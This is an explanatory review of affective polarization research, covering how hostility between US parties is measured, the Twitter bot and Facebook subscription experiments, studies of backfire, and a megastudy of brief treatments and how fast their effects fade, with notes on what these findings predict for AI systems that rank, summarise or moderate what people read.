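# Affective polarization research and the evaluation of AI systems that moderate or shape what people read

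## What affective polarization is, how it is measured, and what transfer to an AI system means

Affective polarization is the difference between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other side. Political scientists began to use the term in 2012 in work on the United States, where most people identify with or lean toward one of two parties, and most of the evidence still comes from there. Researchers have since run many experiments to reduce it by showing people posts from the opposing camp, sending corrective messages, arranging conversations and changing the order of posts in social media feeds. In some recent experiments, a language model, an AI system that reads and writes text, helped carry out the intervention. Companies also use such models to rank, summarise and moderate what people read, so it matters how well the experiments predict the effects of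 those systems on relations between political camps. That depends largely on what each experiment measured, and experiments that use the same terms can measure different things.

*The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States* (Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues, 2019) traces affective polarization to partisanship as a social identity. People who think of themselves as Democrats or Republicans divide others into their own group and the other group. Psychologists have found that even trivial groupings lead people to feel warmly toward their own group and think poorly of the other.

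Affective polarization is distinct from disagreement over policy. Two neighbours can want the same tax rate and still distrust each other because they support different parties. Iyengar and colleagues cite experiments in which news coverage of polarization increased affective polarization while narrowing differences over issues. The two are still related, since people with more extreme views also tend to have stronger feelings about the parties.

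Perceived disagreement is a separate concept, meaning how far apart people believe the two sides are. Americans tend to think both parties are more extreme than they are, and they misjudge the opposing party more than their own. They are also wrong about who belongs to it. In one survey that Iyengar and colleagues describe, the average respondent thought that 38% of Republicans earned more than $250,000 a year, when the true figure was 2.2%. Such errors probably increase dislike, but a person can see the other party accurately and still dislike it.

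Uncivil language is a property of texts, and software can score it. The Perspective API, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, rates posts for toxicity. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) notes that moderators and researchers use it widely. A toxicity score does not measure what the writer or the readers feel about the other party. People can write politely about opponents they despise. An evaluator who uses toxicity to judge whether hostility between the parties has fallen is using a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome of interest.

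### The thermometer and its rivals

Affective polarization is usually measured with the feeling thermometer, a survey question on which respondents rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The American National Election Study, an academic survey, has used it with US voters since the 1960s. The question's wording, given in Good Authority's *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025), defines a rating above 50 as feeling favourable and warm toward the group, below 50 as not caring much for it, and 50 as feeling neither warm nor cold.

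The thermometer gap is a person's rating of their own party minus their rating of the out-party (the party they oppose). For example, a respondent who rates their own party 75 and the out-party 25 has a gap of 50. By Iyengar and colleagues' figures, the national average gap rose from 22.64 points in 1978 to 40.87 in 2016, mainly because people rated the out-party lower. According to Good Authority, the average out-party rating in interviews fell from 48 in 1978 to 31 in 2016 and 26 in 2024, while ratings of people's own party stayed fairly stable from the mid-1970s.

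People who fill in the survey alone rate the out-party roughly six to eight points lower than people who talk to an interviewer, so an online experiment will start from a colder baseline than the interview series. The question covers only favourable and cool or warm feelings, so a low rating does not prove hatred. Ratings also depend on whom respondents have in mind. Campos and Federico (2025), in *A New Measure of Affective Polarization*, discuss an experiment that varied the target of the question. Respondents felt warmer toward the other party's voters than toward the party itself or its politicians. An AI system that improved how ordinary users treat one another might therefore barely change ratings of "the Republican Party".

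Social-distance questions measure how comfortable respondents would be with a neighbour, friend or son-in-law from the other party. In 1960 only 4–5% of Americans said they would be upset if their child married across party lines. By 2010 a third of Democrats and half of Republicans said so. Some of this is distaste for politics in general. Opposition fell sharply when researchers told respondents that the future spouse hardly cared about politics, and rose when the spouse was from the respondent's own party but talked about politics often. Iyengar and colleagues accept this but reply that it cannot explain the increase over time unless people's wish for political agreement at home has also grown, which would itself be a sign of affective polarization.

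Other researchers measure behaviour. In one experiment, participants chose between two applicants for a college scholarship, and about 80% of partisans picked the applicant from their own party. Even when the applicant from the other party had clearly better grades, the chance that a partisan would choose them never rose above 30%. Such tests are harder to dismiss as mere talk, but they lack the decades of past data that the thermometer has.

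Campos and Federico propose a nine-item scale with three parts: othering (seeing the two parties' members as fundamentally different), aversion (disliking and avoiding the other side) and moralization (treating one's party identity as a matter of basic values). The parts correlate differently with other attitudes, which suggests that a single score hides differences between them. Bankert and Zingher (2026) likewise found that common measures of hostility differ in how they relate to the strength of a person's partisanship. The review *Measuring affective polarization* (2026) concludes that seemingly harmless choices about whom respondents rate, on what dimension and in what kind of interview can change results substantially.

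Outside the United States, even how to calculate the gap between in-party and out-party feeling is less obvious. In a parliament with six parties, a supporter of one has five out-parties, and a researcher has to decide whether to average feelings toward all five, count only those in the opposing bloc, or drop the gap. *Affective polarization in Europe* argues that researchers should often measure negative feeling toward parties directly, because it is easier.

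### Reading an effect size

Experimenters report effects in two units. The simpler is thermometer points, which give the difference between the treated group's average and the control group's. The other is the standard deviation, which measures how widely respondents' answers spread around their average. If the thermometer gap has a standard deviation of 30 points in one sample, an effect of 3 points is 0.1 standard deviations. In a more uniform sample with a standard deviation of 20 points, the same effect would be 0.15 standard deviations.

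Converting between standard deviations and points only works if both describe the same quantity, and often they don't. Stray and colleagues, who tested new ranking rules for social media feeds, report a reduction of 0.027 standard deviations and one of 1.5 points. The 1.5 points refer to the thermometer gap, whereas the 0.027 refers to an index that combines thermometer ratings with a question about being friends with people from the other party. It would therefore be a mistake to divide 1.5 by 0.027 and infer a standard deviation of about 56 points.

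A more common source of confusion is that some studies report the gap and others report only warmth toward the out-party. The respondent at 75 and 25 has a gap of 50. If a treatment raises their out-party rating to 35, the gap falls to 40. If it instead lowers their own-party rating to 65, the gap also falls to 40, but they like the other side no better. A study of out-party warmth would record a 10-point rise in the first case and no change in the second. Between 2012 and 2016, the national gap did shrink because Americans cooled toward their own parties. Some papers avoid the ambiguity by choosing a narrower target. *Interventions to reduce partisan animosity* (2022), a review, defines partisan animosity as negative thoughts, feelings and behaviour toward the opposing group, which leaves out feelings about one's own party.

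### Whether a smaller gap is better

Most people who run these experiments treat a smaller gap as an improvement, largely because they fear that hostility harms democracy. The evidence for the most serious harms is contested. Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023), in *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?*, described claims that affective polarization erodes democratic norms as "almost entirely speculative". Campos and Federico also found little support in earlier work for a link between the thermometer gap and democratic norms, although their own scale correlates with support for political violence. Druckman, Green and Iyengar, in *Does affective polarization contribute to democratic backsliding in America?*, think affective polarization has probably made democracy harder to run, and that interventions are worthwhile if they address core causes.

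Even if hostility does some harm, it may have good grounds. Kreiss and McGregor (2023), in *A review and provocation*, argue that groups struggling for equality often cause polarization because they threaten the standing of groups above them. Black Lives Matter, the US movement against police violence and racism, provoked an intense backlash, but Kreiss and McGregor do not think its members should have asked for less to keep the peace. In their view, platforms "should be solving for democracy, not polarization". Good Authority makes the milder point that the parties offer increasingly different visions of the country, voters notice, and it would be a little odd if they did not view the other side less favourably.

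Rostbøll (2024), in *Polarization and the Democratic System*, argues that affective polarization has two opposites, apathy and goodwill toward opponents, which the gap between party ratings does not distinguish. If the invented respondent loses all interest in politics and rates both parties 50, the gap drops from 50 to zero, just as it would if they came to like both parties equally. Rostbøll argues that democracy needs opponents to respect one another as citizens with equal standing, which people can do while disliking each other a good deal.

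Some people who build AI systems to reduce polarization accept such limits. In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel confined their chatbots to topics within the range of productive democratic debate, because they argued that depolarization is not a reasonable goal where one side's position is, for instance, racist. Stray and colleagues call disagreement and conflict a basic feature of democracy and want to make conflict constructive rather than end it. These aims are sensible, but a thermometer gap cannot show whether a system has kept to them, and somebody still has to decide which topics are within the range of productive debate.

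### Kinds of intervention and roles for an AI system

Most attempts to reduce affective polarization belong to one of five families:

- Cross-cutting exposure: people see political content from the side they oppose.
- Counter-messaging: someone replies to or contacts people with messages meant to correct, calm or contradict hostile or false content.
- Correcting misperceptions: people learn that the other party's members are less extreme, or less unlike themselves, than they had supposed.
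- Contact: members of the two camps talk to or work with one another, usually under rules that keep the exchange friendly.
- Reranking: a feed presents its posts in a different order, sometimes with posts added or taken out.

An AI intervener, meaning an AI system that acts on what people read in a public discussion, can deliver any of these interventions. A ranker decides which posts appear near the top. One of the rankers in Stray and colleagues' experiment used a language model to judge whether the average Democrat and the average Republican would both find a political post valuable, and replaced other political content with such posts. A summariser or rewriter condenses a long thread or changes the wording of a post or headline, so readers see other people's views in the model's words. A participant joins the conversation, as Hruschka and Appel's chatbots did when they argued against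 users' most polarized opinions. A moderator removes posts, hides them or warns the people who wrote them.

One product can fill several of these roles at once. The roles differ in how much a user can notice. The people who talked to Hruschka and Appel's chatbots knew they were talking to an AI, but the reader of a reranked feed cannot easily tell which posts have been moved too far down to be seen.

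### What has to match

Transfer means using an effect measured in one setting to predict the effect in another. Suppose a company reads that a treatment lowered the thermometer gap by two points and wants to predict the same effect for its own product. Several features of the two settings have to match, or differ in ways whose consequences the company understands.

A study's results may depend on who took part and what treatment they received. Of the participants in Stray and colleagues' study, 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and all of them used social media on a desktop computer and were willing to keep a research extension in their browser for at least a week. Hruschka and Appel built their chatbots on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that newer models have long since surpassed. Giving the same instructions to a newer model would produce different conversations and therefore,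 strictly speaking, a different treatment.

The outcome measured must also match the outcome of interest. Stray and colleagues detected a change in their polarization index but not in empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence, so a company concerned about violence cannot rely on the index result.

Setting covers the circumstances of the treatment, including the country, the platform, and whether one user's feed changes or everyone's. If a platform changed its ranking for everyone, people might start to write their posts differently. Stray and colleagues expect this would enlarge the effect they measured, which is plausible, but their design could not test it.

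Duration includes both the length of the treatment and the delay before researchers measure the result. A study's timing relative to elections also matters. Iyengar and colleagues report that in recent US election cycles, people were 50–150% more affectively polarized by election day than a year earlier, so an effect found in the last weeks of a campaign may not hold when no election is near.

Researchers who apply results from one population or place to another already worry about all of this. With an AI intervener, transfer also depends on whether the intervener is a fixed treatment or an optimising one. In a fixed treatment, the experimenters set the content or the rule beforehand and do not change it in response to results. In an optimising intervener, training or search selects the system's actions because they score well on some objective, such as time on site or a low toxicity rating.

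A system can use AI without belonging to the second group. Stray and colleagues' rankers relied on language models, but each applied a rule that its designers had written in advance. The boundary can be unclear, because a ranker that sorts posts by score also selects high scorers, although it does so by a fixed rule.

A researcher might write ten calming replies to angry comments, post them at random and measure how readers feel afterwards. A company might instead let a system try thousands of replies and keep those followed by the lowest toxicity scores. The researcher's result is about those ten replies, and the company's system may end up using none of them.

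## Showing people the other side: the Twitter experiment of 2018 and the Facebook experiment of 2021

A feed can show any user posts from any account, so exposing people to opposing views is one of the easiest interventions for an AI system to deliver. Two large field experiments in the United States tested this on people's real social media accounts. On Twitter, Republicans became more conservative after researchers paid them to follow a liberal account. On Facebook, people offered news from the other side became slightly less hostile to the opposing party. The results look contradictory mainly because the researchers measured different things.

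### Paying people to follow a bot

In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) tested whether contact with opponents' views would soften people's own views or strengthen them. Under the backfire hypothesis, people argue in their heads against a message that conflicts with their attitudes and end up more committed to what they already believed. The researchers also expected backfire to be more likely among conservatives.

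A survey firm recruited 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who visited Twitter at least three times a week. In October 2017 they received $11 for filling in a ten-minute survey and giving their Twitter names. A week later the researchers offered a randomly chosen group another $11 to follow a bot (an automated account) for a month. They said the bot would retweet 24 messages a day but did not reveal what the messages would be about. Republicans got a liberal bot and Democrats a conservative one.

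To decide what the bots would retweet, Bail and colleagues began with the Twitter accounts of 563 elected officials and presidential candidates and collected the accounts those politicians followed. After removing government agencies and foreign accounts, among others, they had 4,176 accounts belonging to politicians, opinion leaders, media organisations and nonprofit groups. They scored each account from liberal to conservative based on who followed whom. Each bot retweeted a random sample from its own side of the scale, excluding accounts near the middle.

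About 65% of the Democrats and 57% of the Republicans who received the offer accepted it. The researchers paid participants up to $18 more to answer weekly quizzes on what the bot had retweeted, to check that they were reading. The bot also tweeted a picture of an animal twice a day and deleted it just before the quiz. About half of the followers could identify the animal.

The main outcome was a score on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative, based on responses to ten policy statements. The table gives the estimated change after a month and the number of people each estimate describes. Positive numbers mean a shift toward more conservative views.

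| Group | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone offered the bot | +0.12 (316) | −0.02 (416) |
| Followed the bot all month | +0.19 (181) | −0.04 (271) |
| Answered some quiz questions correctly | +0.31 (121) | −0.05 (211) |
| Answered every quiz question correctly | +0.60 (53) | −0.14 (66) |

All four Republican estimates are statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them. None of the Democratic ones is.

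The larger estimates in the lower rows of the Republican column are little evidence that people who read more moved further right. The first row compares everyone offered the bot with everyone not offered it. To estimate the effect on people who complied, researchers in essence divide the first row's figure by the share who complied, assuming that the offer changed nobody else. Of the 316 Republicans, 121 (38%) answered some questions correctly, and 0.12 divided by 0.38 is about 0.31. The test statistics barely differ between rows (2.68, 2.73, 2.73 and 2.53), as one would expect from a single effect rescaled. Accepting the 0.60 estimate means believing that Republicans who followed the bot all month but missed one quiz question were completely unaffected. The figure to use is 0.12 points, or 0.11 standard deviations, which Bail and colleagues call their most cautious estimate.

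They could not say why it happened. The bots increased both the amount of politics in people's feeds and the amount of opposing politics. The liberal bot may also have exposed Republicans to more women and members of ethnic minorities. Its material came from prominent political figures, who tend to be more polarized than ordinary voters.

None of the ten policy statements in the Twitter experiment concerns feelings toward Democrats or Republicans, but the experiment is often cited as though it had measured affective polarization, or polarization in general. For example, *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* discusses it under the heading "Polarization" and presents the Facebook experiment's finding on affective polarization as contrary to the Twitter result.

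### Offering subscriptions on Facebook

In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (2021), Levy measured feelings toward the parties directly. Levy recruited American adults through Facebook advertisements in February and March 2018, and 37,494 of them completed a first survey. At the end of the survey, a random third saw buttons for subscribing to four liberal outlets, normally HuffPost, MSNBC, *The New York Times* and *Slate*. Another third saw buttons for four conservative outlets, normally Fox News, *National Review*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Times*. The rest saw no buttons. Levy did not pay participants to subscribe but told them that doing so could expose them to new perspectives. Among people offered outlets from the opposing side, 48% subscribed to at least one, compared with 59% of those offered outlets from their own side.

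After that, Facebook's algorithm determined which of the outlets' posts appeared in participants' feeds, and participants could read the posts, ignore them or unsubscribe from the outlets. Levy used a browser extension to record what 1,835 of them saw and visited on a computer. Over two weeks, offering people opposing outlets raised visits to those outlets' websites from 1.70 to about 3.04 per person. People did not offset this by reading less opposing news elsewhere. The effect on the slant of their news weakened over the following weeks but was still detectable after twelve.

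About two months after the offer, 17,635 participants took a final survey. The political slant of the outlets had no detectable effect on their opinions about current issues and politicians. The estimated effect was 0.005 standard deviations, and Levy could rule out anything larger than 0.8% of the distance between liberals and conservatives. He also found no sign that persuasion among some participants and backfire among others had cancelled out in the average.

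Hostility toward the other party did fall. Levy combined five measures into an index: the thermometer gap, two questions about taking each party's point of view, one about whether each party has good ideas, and one about a child marrying someone from the opposing party. People offered opposing outlets scored 0.03 standard deviations lower than people offered outlets from their own side. For those who subscribed when offered, the estimate was 0.06. The thermometer gap narrowed by 0.58 and 0.96 points respectively, but these two estimates are significant only at the 10% level. Attitudes toward the opposing party drove the result, not just cooler feelings toward people's own side.

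These small effects come from comparing people offered opposing news with people offered more news from their own side. A company that wants to add opposing posts to an existing feed needs a comparison with people who were offered nothing, and the evidence from that comparison is weaker. Most of the difference seemed to come from the opposing outlets. But 49% of the control group completed the final survey, compared with 46% of each treated group, and under the least favourable assumptions about that imbalance, Levy's range of possible effects included zero.

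Levy also changed the index after registering the plan for the study. The *Online Appendix* explains that the index was originally going to include three measures of whether people would like or share a post about hearing both sides of a story. Levy dropped them because they were almost unrelated to partisanship and because many participants had withdrawn access to their posts during the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data. The effect remains significant when all eight measures are included, but there was no effect on the three behavioural measures alone.

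Levy suggests that participants felt warmer toward the other party without agreeing with it more because they learned some of its arguments and understood its positions better, but did not find the arguments important enough to change their minds. The largest change was in how hard participants found it to see things from each party's point of view. Levy found no strong effect on what they knew about current events, and no significant change in how extreme they thought each party was. The explanation fits these results, but the experiment did not test it separately.

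### What Facebook's algorithm left out

In the first two weeks, people offered outlets from their own side saw 64 extra posts from them. People offered opposing outlets saw only 31. To find out why, Levy wrote the number of posts a person sees from an outlet as a product:

posts seen = subscription × share of the feed × total posts viewed

The first term is whether the person subscribed, the second is the share of their feed that comes from the outlet once they have subscribed, and the third is how much of Facebook they look at. Levy then calculated how many more posts from opposing outlets people would have seen if each term in turn had matched its value for friendly outlets. The second term, which depends on the algorithm, made the largest difference. People who subscribed to an opposing outlet received fewer of its posts than subscribers to a friendly outlet received from theirs.

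Facebook's algorithm ranked posts by signals that are correlated with politics, such as a user's past clicks. Levy does not conclude that Facebook set out to hide opposing views. He also found some evidence, again only at the 10% level, that people used Facebook less after being offered opposing outlets. If that is right, a platform that wants people to stay longer has a reason to show them less opposing news.

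Levy also estimated that the thermometer gap would be 3.94 points smaller if people saw equal amounts of friendly and opposing news in their feeds. This is much larger than any effect the experiment measured directly, and it deserves less confidence because it assumes that the offers changed feelings only by changing the share of opposing news in the feed. It also doesn't account for the chance that users would move to another platform if Facebook changed everyone's feed so much.

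### The later record of backfire

Backfire was already in doubt before the Twitter experiment. Bail and colleagues noted that two recent studies of factual corrections had failed to reproduce it. Long exposure to opposing opinions is a different treatment, which later researchers tested in several ways.

*Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* (Casas, Menchen-Trevino and Wojcieszak, 2022) describes a study in which backfire should appear if it is common. Every other day for twelve days, the researchers asked American liberals to read a political article on *Breitbart*, *The American Spectator* or *The Blaze*, and conservatives to read one on *Mother Jones*, *Democracy Now* or *The Nation*. Participants received incentives to take part and had to paste in the article's link and write a short reaction. Browsing records showed that they spent an average of two minutes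 and 40 seconds on each article.

The final analysis compared 505 treated people with 279 controls. The treated group did not become more extreme in their policy views or colder toward the other party, and people with strong party identities reacted no worse than others. Participants did become a little more negative toward people who disagreed with them on particular issues, such as immigration, but these effects disappeared once Casas and colleagues corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested. Fewer than 10% of the written reactions contained uncivil language, and readers rated the outlets as fairly moderate. With 784 people, the study was too small to detect an improvement the size of Levy's, so its null result does not contradict his and is better evidence against a large backfire than against an improvement of that size.

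Casas and colleagues also review three survey experiments by Guess and Coppock, who showed people information that contradicted their views on contentious issues and found no backfire. Guess and Coppock concluded that such effects "are the exception, not the rule".

*The consequences of online partisan media* (2021) reports a longer field experiment with 1,037 Americans during the 2018 midterm campaign. According to the University of Illinois, the researchers asked a third of the participants to set their browser's homepage to Fox News for a month and another third to set it to HuffPost. The researchers found little evidence of a direct effect on opinions or feelings, but both groups trusted the mainstream media less up to a year later. An evaluator who measured only the thermometer gap would have missed this loss of trust.

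One later Twitter experiment did find a form of backfire. Yang, Qureshi and Zaman (2020), in *Mitigating the Backfire Effect Using Pacing and Leading*, studied 1,336 users who had posted strongly anti-immigration messages and agreed to follow bots that looked like human users. One bot posted a pro-immigration tweet every day for about three months and also liked the tweets of half its followers. The followers whose tweets it liked used the word "illegals" more often than the control group did. Another bot began by agreeing with its followers and gradually shifted toward supporting immigration. Combining this approach with likes worked best.

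The outcome was how often people used one hostile word, and Yang and colleagues stress that their findings have many limitations. Someone who argues with a pro-immigration post may well use the word more without having changed their opinion of immigrants, let alone of Democrats. The results do suggest that the way a message is delivered matters, since the same pro-immigration tweets produced a worse response when the bot also liked people's posts, perhaps because the likes made its tweets more visible.

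These studies suggest that backfire is uncommon but possible. The 2018 result among Republicans was statistically strong and the researchers had predicted it, so there is no good reason to dismiss it as an accident. But people who use it to predict the usual effect of opposing content are relying on an unusual case.

### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

The two experiments seem to conflict largely because they focused on different outcomes. Bail and colleagues mainly measured policy ideology, while Levy found a reduction in hostility toward the opposing party. Both results can hold, since a person can become more conservative and a little less hostile to Democrats at the same time. But Levy also measured political opinions and found no shift in either direction. The experiments do differ on that outcome, and the difference must come from the treatments, the participants or chance.

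Bail and colleagues' bots drew heavily on politicians and other prominent partisans, whereas Levy offered people news organisations. Levy thinks it plausible that opposing opinion leaders upset people more than opposing outlets do. The difference in sources is one of degree, because the bots also retweeted media organisations and the outlets on Facebook had clear political leanings. Extreme sources do not seem to be enough to cause backfire, since Casas and colleagues found little backfire when they sent liberals to *Breitbart*.

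Bail and colleagues suggested that future work should try messengers who are not elites. Saveski, Gillani and colleagues came close in *Perspective-taking to Reduce Affective Polarization on Social Media* (2021). They gave 1,611 Twitter users a button that replaced their feed with one reconstructed from another user's account. People shown opposing feeds clicked, liked and retweeted more, but did not better understand why others held those views. Understanding improved when the researchers first asked people to think of a disagreement with a friend. The researchers did not measure warmth toward the parties, so the study does not show whether ordinary messengers reduce dislike, though it suggests that changing the messenger alone is not enough.

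Levy's participants also had more choice. They could decline the offer, skip posts or unsubscribe, so the people who read opposing news were mostly those willing to. Bail and colleagues paid people to keep following a bot whose politics they had not known in advance, tested them on its posts every week and, as Levy notes, asked them to turn off the algorithm that sorted their timeline. Conservatives who would normally avoid liberal politicians therefore had a reason to read them. Payment alone is probably not the explanation, since Casas and colleagues also used incentives, though their participants could choose which articles to read.

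The dose of opposing content was far larger on Twitter. A bot sent out 24 retweets a day, or 336 in two weeks. Levy's offer of opposing outlets added 31 posts in the same time, when a typical participant's feed contained more than 2,300 posts of all kinds. The comparison is rough, because Twitter users did not see every retweet and Levy could not count posts viewed on phones. Still, if repeated exposure gradually irritates people, that effect would have had much more chance to appear on Twitter. None of these experiments varied messenger, choice and dose separately, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

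### Predictions for a system that inserts opposing posts

If an AI system selects two dozen posts a day from opposing politicians and commentators and puts them into users' feeds, the closest match is Bail and colleagues' experiment. Based on its results, Republicans' policy views would move to the right by about a tenth of a standard deviation after a month, while Democrats' views would show no detectable change. Those results don't show how the thermometer gap would change. It might grow, since people with more extreme views tend to have stronger partisan feelings. But that is a correlation between people, and in Levy's experiment feelings changed while opinions did not.

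If the system inserts about two posts a day from opposing news outlets, Levy's experiment is the closer match. Based on its results, after two months the gap should be about half a point to one point smaller than if users had received more news from their own side, and political opinions should not change. The upper figure applies to people who agreed to subscribe. A system that inserts posts without asking will also reach people who would have refused, and Levy has no estimate of how they would react. The lower figure doesn't provide one, because it averages in people who declined the offer and so never received the subscriptions.

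Of the two predictions, Levy's of a small improvement has better support, as long as the company treats it as the upper end of the range. Stray and colleagues' ranker that added balanced news to feeds lowered their polarization index by 0.044 standard deviations, which is close to Levy's result. But *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that cutting like-minded content by about a third for 23,377 users raised cross-cutting exposure but had no measurable effect on affective polarization. A reasonable forecast is therefore that showing people opposing news will reduce the thermometer gap by between zero and one point. The evidence gives little reason to expect dislike of the other party to rise. It is also of little use for predicting the effects of conversations with opponents, which are a different treatment.

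The forecast is less certain for posts by politicians, and a company that inserts them should measure policy views separately for each party. It is also less certain if the system chooses posts in a new way. Levy set the list of outlets, but Facebook's 2018 algorithm picked which of their stories people saw, so the small fall in hostility is an effect of both the outlets and the algorithm. A system that showed the angriest headlines from the same outlets would be a different treatment.

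## Short one-off treatments: 77 interventions compared, and how fast their effects fade

Adding opposing news to people's feeds changed feelings toward the other party by at most about one point on a feeling thermometer. Researchers have produced much larger changes with short videos, articles and exercises designed to make people like their opponents more. Participants usually complete the treatment in an online survey and answer questions about the other party a few minutes later. Most of the change disappears within two weeks.

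The evidence comes mainly from two American projects. *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues, 2024) reports a megastudy, a single experiment that compares many treatments using the same questions and control group. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) combined the results of separate studies in a meta-analysis, then tested whether larger or repeated doses work better. Both projects measured animosity toward the other party, so the effects they found cannot come from people liking their own party less.

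### Twenty-five treatments in one experiment

The megastudy, also known as the Strengthening Democracy Challenge, began with an open call that offered authorship and cash prizes. In response, 419 people in 17 countries submitted 252 treatments, more than 50 of which came from practitioners such as nonprofit staff. Each treatment had to fit into a survey and take less than eight minutes, one of the study's leaders said in the Niskanen Center interview *How to reduce partisan animosity*. A panel of 29 academics and practitioners helped choose the 25 most promising treatments, 18 of which had not appeared in earlier research.

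The 32,059 participants came from opt-in internet panels, with quotas to match the demographics of Democrats and Republicans. Each received one treatment or joined a control group. The researchers averaged two measures of animosity, a feeling thermometer and a game in which participants divided 50 cents with a stranger who supported the other party. People in the control group gave the stranger 17.6 cents on average, and treated people gave about 2.2 cents more. Treatments that improved thermometer ratings most also tended to increase giving most, which makes it less likely that people were just giving polite answers.

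Twenty-three of the 25 treatments reduced animosity. The average reduction across all 25 was 5.0 points on a 100-point scale. An earlier draft, *Megastudy Identifying Successful Interventions to Strengthen Americans' Democratic Attitudes* (2022), reports that academics had expected only 47% of the treatments to work and practitioners 56%. The table shows the four largest effects and some of the smaller ones.

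| Treatment | Change in animosity (points) |
|---|---|
| Video of British people bonding despite political disagreements | −10.5 |
| Text saying that most Americans are tired of conflict and that news media create division to gain audiences | −10.2 |
| Text about a national identity that both parties share | −9.2 |
| Videos of Americans describing what others may miss about them | −9.0 |
| Text about moral concerns that everyone shares | −5.1 |
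| Feedback on how much the parties' policy views overlap | −3.4 |
| Imagining one's own views after a different upbringing | −1.8 |
| Text saying that one's own party will dominate politics | +0.6 (not significant) |

The video was originally a brewery's commercial. In it, according to *Political polarization threatens fairness and reciprocity in the USA*, pairs of strangers assemble furniture, find out that they disagree about an issue such as feminism or climate change, and decide to stay and discuss it over a beer.

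The most effective treatments showed likeable people with different politics or emphasised an identity that both sides share. Information about policy was less effective. One of the 25 treatments, a chatbot that asked people to guess where the parties stood on various issues and then corrected them, lowered animosity by only 3.3 points. Correcting factual mistakes about the other side's policies may therefore not be the best way for an AI system to calm political arguments.

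### How much remains after two weeks

About two weeks later, Voelkel and colleagues surveyed 8,644 of the participants again. These participants came from the control groups and ten of the treatment groups, including the seven with the largest initial effects. Six of the ten treatments still reduced animosity. On average, the effects were 32% of their original size, so a 10-point reduction would have shrunk to about three points.

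Holliday and colleagues combined results for 77 treatments from 25 published studies. The average treatment reduced animosity by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale. According to Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025), 75% of the initial improvement disappeared after one week, and almost all of it within two. That would leave about 1.4 points after a week. If the effect kept shrinking at the same rate, about 0.3 points, or 6% of the original effect, would remain after two weeks.

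The megastudy's figure of 32% is much higher, possibly because the researchers mostly followed up their strongest treatments. But even 32% of the megastudy's average effect is only 1.6 points. Levy's small Facebook effect seems less weak by comparison because it was still detectable after two months, although people could keep reading the outlets during that time.

The immediate effect sounds more or less impressive depending on the comparison. Voelkel and colleagues equate their 5.0-point effect with about eight years of the rise in animosity between 1978 and 2016. Dartmouth notes that the meta-analysis's average effect is smaller than the 7% rise between the 2016 and 2020 elections alone. Both comparisons can be correct, because animosity rose faster in those four years than it had on average since 1978. The first is more misleading, though, because it compares a change that mostly disappears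 in two weeks with one that built up over years.

Some treatments had very large immediate effects that faded completely. More in Common's *A Promising Method to Build Trust in Information and Reduce Partisan Animosity* describes a method almost twice as effective as the best one in the megastudy. Participants watched a member of the other party present information about that party, and then watched a member of their own party react to it. American Values' *We can reduce political divisiveness but there's a catch* reports an improvement of 22 points for Republicans and 18 for Democrats. A week later, animosity had returned to its original level.

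The effects of real conversations can fade too. *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization* reports an experiment in which members of opposing parties talked about their perfect day. The conversations immediately reversed about two decades of growth in affective polarization, but the effect did not last three months.

The decay has at least two explanations. Keskintürk (2025), in *Experiments Can't Reduce Partisan Animosity*, argues that a treatment briefly brings considerations to mind without changing underlying attitudes, which form early in life and stay fairly stable. Westwood, in the Dartmouth article, points to political and media systems that reward outrage and work against any attempt to change individuals. Both could be true. If these systems were the main cause, repeated treatments might counteract their influence, and Holliday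 and colleagues tested repetition directly.

### Larger doses and repeated doses

In one experiment with 3,500 respondents, Holliday and colleagues gave people several treatments in one sitting ("stacking"). In another, with more than 5,000 respondents, they repeated treatment over time as a "booster shot". They found no evidence that either approach made the reduction in animosity substantially larger or more durable. They concluded that such treatments are useful for studying the psychology of polarization but are "not, on their own, a scalable solution" to conflict across a society. They think lasting change will probably depend on how political leaders behave and on changing the incentives that encourage conflict.

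An AI developer might reply that cost was the real obstacle. A company that uses a language model to write the messages can send millions of people a personalized one every day at almost no extra cost.

The reply would be strong if the effects of separate messages added up. Suppose each message reduces animosity by *d* points and a fraction *r* of any existing reduction survives until the next message. After many messages, the total reduction just after each one would be:

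total reduction = *d* / (1 − *r*)

With *d* = 5.4 and three quarters of the effect lost each week, weekly messages would reduce animosity toward the other party by 7.2 points. For daily messages, *r* is about 0.82 and the reduction would be about 30 points. That is more than the entire 21.9-point rise that Voelkel and colleagues report between 1978 and 2016.

Holliday and colleagues' experiments don't support this arithmetic. Treatments given in a single sitting have almost no time to fade between doses, so if their effects added up, two 5-point treatments would produce a reduction of nearly 10 points. The results suggest that later doses add much less than the first, which is a separate problem from the cost of repeating them.

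These experiments don't show what a permanent system would do, because nobody in them received a new message every day for a year. A constant stream of messages might keep renewing a temporary effect without producing a lasting one. Some researchers make a similar argument about feeds, that the effects of changing one can last because the feed is continuous. Voelkel and colleagues thought repeated exposure through feeds, political journalism or education might be particularly promising, but they warned that people outside a paid survey may pay less attention to a treatment and will see other information that contradicts it.

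*Durably reducing partisan animosity through multiple scalable treatments* (Hall, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) reports somewhat more encouraging evidence on repetition. Participants received three brief treatments over a week, which showed members of the two parties interacting positively, learning accurate information about each other's views and discovering similarities. At least a month later, participants still felt less animosity toward the other party's members in general and toward one member they knew personally. In the booster experiment, Holliday and colleagues addressed a different question and found that repetition added little. A small but persistent effect would be consistent with both results. The choice of treatments may also matter, since Hall and colleagues combined three approaches that had already looked promising.

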